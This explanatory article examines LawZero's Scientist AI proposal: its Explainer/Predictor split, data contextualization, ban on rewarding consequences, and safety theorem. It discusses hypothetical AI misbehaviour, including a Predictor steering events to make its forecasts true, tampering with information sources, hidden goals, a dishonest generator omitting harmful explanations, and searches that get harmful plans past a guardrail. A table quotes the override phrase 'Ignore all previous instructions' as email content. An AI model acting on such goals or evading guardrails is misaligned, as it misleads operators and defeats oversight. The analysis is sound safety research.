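Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. One part would suggest explanations, and another would judge how probable they are. Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed it in February 2025, and four months later Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work. LawZero has published designs and a safety argument, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published results from a trained version.

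### From sampling theories to suggesting statements

The 2025 design has two neural networks. A world model samples theories in proportion to their prior times their likelihood. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior. An inference machine answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains this division using the game of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, but which takes a large network to play well. If the world is similar, a modest amount of real data could identify good theories, which could then be used to generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine.

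In this design, GFlowNet losses could be used to sample theories, train the inference machine, write short explanations when a question comes in, and choose informative experiments. They were attractive because a GFlowNet loss reaches zero only at the target distribution, so more computation should bring the network closer to it. The proposal also named other methods with this property, including some related to diffusion models. It cautioned that researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

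In their July 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues still require a training objective that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior, but they no longer specify which one to use.

The division of labor changed more. The 2025 world model has to sample theories in the right proportions, because those proportions represent the probability the system assigns to each theory. In the 2026 design, the Explainer network only proposes statements, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split between a "generator" and an "estimator".

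### Recording who said what

Before training, LawZero would rewrite the data in a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the source made a claim, the truth of that claim becomes a hidden variable, as the reasoning was in the 2023 experiments. Records from the chemical plant might look like this:

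| Original | Record used in training | Hidden statement |
|---|---|---|
| A gauge reading of 140 bar | The gauge read 140 bar at 02:05 | None required |
| "The gauge is faulty", in the log | The night operator wrote at 02:10 that the gauge was faulty | The gauge is faulty |
| "Ignore all previous instructions", in an email | An email contained these words | None required |

Suppose the gauge has a 60 percent chance of being faulty before anyone reads the log. If the operator blames a faulty gauge 80 percent of the time and a working one 40 percent of the time, the note raises the probability of a fault to 75 percent. If the operator always blames the gauge, the probability stays at 60 percent, even after ten later reports copy the note. An ordinary language model trained on those copies would learn to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet full of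 claims that the Earth is flat. When the sources are recorded, the system learns mainly about the people who make the claims.

In subjects such as history and psychology, nearly all the data would be claims, so the Predictor would have little direct practice in judging facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer includes the claim being true among its suggestions. The Predictor then assigns a probability to the claim being true, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the claim's truth helps explain the records.

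The Predictor may still misinterpret the hidden statement. For example, it could take "The gauge is faulty" to mean "a sensible operator would say that the gauge is faulty". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning, because one fact about the gauge can explain readings, repairs and conflicting reports more compactly than a separate account of each speaker. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking that the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

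For the final system, LawZero intends to train the Predictor from random weights rather than fine-tune a language model, because existing models have already learned to imitate people, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data as an early test, and the 2025 proposal recommended adapting language models as temporary guardrails.

### How the Explainer and the Predictor work together

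The Predictor can answer a question directly or use a few relevant statements that the Explainer generates, sometimes linked in a chain or a graph. When it uses these statements, the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, samples truth values from those estimates, answers the question under each sampled combination and averages the answers.

In the plant, the question is how likely harm is if the plant keeps running. With the earlier figures, an exact Predictor would give these estimates:

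| Suggested statement | Probability that it is true | Harm if true | Harm if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway reaction is under way | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| The valve is stuck | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.137 | 0.11 |

With an exact Predictor, the average is the same whichever statement the Explainer suggests, because the Predictor already accounts for everything left unmentioned. The Explainer matters because real networks are inexact. Suppose the Predictor leaves out runaway reactions unless a statement mentions them. When the Explainer suggests only the stuck valve, the Predictor puts the chance of harm with a working valve at 0.01 instead of 0.137. The average falls to 0.022, below the threshold of 0.05, so the plant keeps running. Suggesting the runaway reaction makes the Predictor judge it explicitly.

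The Explainer needs to cover the relevant possibilities, but unlike the sampler in the 2025 design, it doesn't need to produce them in the right proportions. A perfect posterior sampler would seldom draw an explanation whose probability is 0.001. An Explainer could suggest that explanation every time, and the Predictor would still give it a probability of 0.001.

It also explains why LawZero accepts an untrusted generator. If the generator produces the explanation that saboteurs have entered the plant, a neutral estimator can give it a low probability, so it does little harm. But no later step corrects a biased estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the generator and estimator to a powerful prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier in the theory of proof systems.

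The comparison with a prover holds for false suggestions but not for missing ones. If a prover produces no proof, nothing is accepted, which is safe. But if a generator omits the explanations under which an action is harmful, the estimate of harm can fall and a dangerous action can be accepted. A dishonest generator could therefore cause harm without stating anything false, and an honest one could do so by accident if it had lost a mode during training.

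The rule about including claims helps only if someone has described the danger in a record relevant to the question. Omissions during training matter too, because the Predictor learns about hidden statements by judging the ones the Explainer suggests. If the Explainer stops suggesting runaway reactions, the Predictor's unaided estimates may get worse. A second search aimed at harmful explanations could reduce this risk, but only a Predictor that is accurate without prompting would remove it.

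### The ban on rewarding consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A Predictor could learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for being right about events that its own answers had influenced. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor because of the actual or predicted effects of its answers. This rule also applies to choosing among saved versions of a model, so a company that kept the version its customers liked best would break it even if every training update had complied.

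The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It trains on questions of the form "what would happen if the published answer were q?", but what happens after publication doesn't feed back into that training run. Developers can add those events as ordinary records to the data for a later model.

Publishing a forecast can make it true. Suppose publishing a 2 percent forecast of a bank run leaves the real chance at 2 percent, while publishing a 90 percent forecast starts a panic that raises it to 90 percent. Either forecast would be correct. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to separate code with written, audited criteria, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

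Whether a GFlowNet loss obeys the ban depends on the reward, so the loss alone doesn't make a model safe. If an explanation's reward is its prior times the likelihood of stored gauge readings, nothing that happens after the model gives the explanation can affect training. But the plant's owners could instead reward explanations by how often operators keep the plant running after reading them. If that happens 90 percent of the time for "faulty gauge", 50 percent for "stuck valve" and 5 percent for "runaway reaction", a sampler with zero loss would produce them about 62, 34 and 3 percent of the time, whatever the evidence, and would mislead the operators.

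Bengio and colleagues also object to training on human approval, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. This objection applies to preference tuning with trajectory balance as well as with PPO. The experiment chooser in the 2025 proposal is a harder case, because its GFlowNet would be rewarded for the information an experiment is expected to yield, which is an effect in the world. The proposal noted that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and suggested excluding tampering from the experiments it could consider.

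The formal version of the ban, consequence invariance, compares futures that are equally likely under the prior. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a contract goes to plant A or plant B. A training process that favored Predictors whose answers helped plant A would favor different Predictors if the two outcomes were swapped, so it would violate consequence invariance.

This protection has gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence its direction. Left-right symmetry rules out a Predictor that always steers the number toward +5, but not one that steers it toward 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the property is hard to verify from a system's behavior and that its exact relation to the informal ban needs more work.

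### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a Predictor used by a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). For example, if an answer about making a toxin would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 30 percent, the log-odds would rise by 3.7, and a guardrail with a limit below 3.7 would withhold the answer.

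A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a second limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Among randomly initialized Predictors with about the same loss, some fraction is dangerous. R is the largest such fraction at any loss level, and C is the largest factor by which training increases the fraction at any loss level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

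The proof takes only a few lines. It sorts the Predictors that training could produce into groups with similar losses. In each group, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all groups is also at most C × R. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, each over 100 critical conversation turns. For this harm to occur, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all of them.

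They present this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number may make dangerous Predictors look much rarer than they are, because a network's answers all come from the same weights. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognize gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of Predictors had that blind spot, about 1 percent would be dangerous. Mode collapse can create such blind spots, because a model that has lost an explanation omits it from every answer that depends on it.

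The argument for a small C is that no training signal points toward dangerous Predictors, so training could favor them only by accident. This is a reasonable argument that the Predictor won't learn to pursue a particular harmful goal. It is a weaker argument that the Predictor won't have blind spots, because ordinary features of training, such as sparse data or poor exploration, can cause them.

A tiny R also gives little assurance without a limit on C. If R were 10^−20,000 and training produced a dangerous Predictor one time in 100, C would be at least 10^19,998. Nobody can compute either number directly. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

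The theorem itself needs only the limit on C and the condition that training never produces Predictors that were impossible at the start. The wider case for accuracy and safety makes several further assumptions:

- The set of causal models includes a correct one.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer the answers.
- The training objective reaches zero only at the posterior, and training gives enough weight to questions about safety.
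- Training doesn't reward consequences.
- A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind the guardrail.
- Withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

The last two can fail in ordinary use. If 1,000 released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.005 and the effects added up, the total increase of 5 would multiply the odds by about 150. A limit on each answer might not catch this. In the plant, withholding a warning about a runaway reaction would be more dangerous than giving it.

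This theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimate, unlike the 2024 harm bounds, which limit the true probability of harm. If the data give no hint that a reaction can run away, a Predictor that approves running the plant can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. The safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by limited data or computation, attacks through adversarial questions, or groups of Predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

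### Could the Predictor have hidden goals?

A network trained only to predict might still develop goals. The 2025 proposal argued that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable under the prior, and a complicated plan would take many more. This is a good reason to expect few such theories in the posterior. It is a weaker reason to expect the Predictor to have no hidden goals, because its weights come from an imperfect search for that posterior and could contain goals the posterior doesn't.

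Fornasiere and colleagues describe the problem as keeping the network safe throughout training. Neither a randomly initialized network nor the posterior has coherent goals, but the network could develop some during training. The ban on rewarding consequences is meant to remove the main cause of such goals.

Bengio and colleagues add that a harmful goal would have to either appear in the Explainer's suggestions, where people could read it, or distort many answers about harm, which would raise the training loss. They argue that this distortion would be hard to hide in a chain of reasoning, because the probabilities of the steps have to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

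The same network judges all the steps, however, so one bias could affect every step without making the chain inconsistent. The training loss would reveal the bias only if training included questions on which it mattered. When the Predictor answers without the Explainer, there is no reasoning to inspect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may have beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting all of a model's knowledge.

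### Could it compete, and in time?

Companies want AI systems that act, and they already have large models trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. A safer design trained from random weights could arrive too late or perform too poorly to replace those models. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio replied that the approach would not take a decade. He said it could use the same raw data as current models and much of the same technology, but with a different training objective and the data presented differently.

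Bengio and colleagues also argue that the Predictor need not lose the abilities of an ordinary language model, though they say they have not tested this claim. For any unfinished text, one could ask the Predictor how probable each possible next word is, and the answers would reproduce a language model's predictions. The Predictor's format can therefore express the same knowledge, but training might be less efficient.

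Public evidence is limited. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations. The models often did, but the experiment did not involve training a Predictor or an Explainer. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

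Ordinary models have become better at the Predictor's central task. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models broke Bayes' rule when they answered immediately but came close to exact posteriors when they could reason first. This suggests that an accurate estimator may be easier to build than it seemed in 2025. It also weakens the accuracy argument for training a new system from random weights, so LawZero's case depends more on its argument that models trained to imitate and please people may have goals of their own.

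Another objection is that a system that never experiments will leave some scientific questions open, because passive observation can't distinguish Markov-equivalent causal graphs. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. When two theories fit the data equally well, their system averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. People or separate, audited code could still run experiments and add the results to the data. This would be slower, but it would keep the decision to act outside the Predictor.

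### What happens when someone builds an agent on top?

Anyone with access to an accurate Predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking how likely each of many actions is to achieve a goal and taking the one most likely to succeed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build an agent in much this way after the guardrail, although critics have treated this possibility as a flaw in the plan. LawZero's agent would query the Predictor about a safety goal as well as the user's goal.

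A search for good actions can also find harmful ones that the Predictor mistakenly approves. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A single harmful plan would almost certainly be rejected, but a program that tried 10,000 different ones would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors were independent. Bengio compares the problem to jailbreaks, which are prompts that people craft to get past a model's safety training.

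Part of Bengio's answer is for the Predictor to report how uncertain each estimate is. If it estimated a 3 percent chance of harm, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent, a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold could reject the action. This would stop plans that exploit uncertain estimates, but not plans that exploit wrong estimates reported with low uncertainty. The protection therefore depends on the Predictor's calibration on unfamiliar questions, which no one has measured for this system.

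The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent. Training the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions would also bring back the consequence-based signal that the design excludes. Bengio says similar mathematics can provide guarantees for an agent, but LawZero describes this as current research and doesn't appear to have published the argument.
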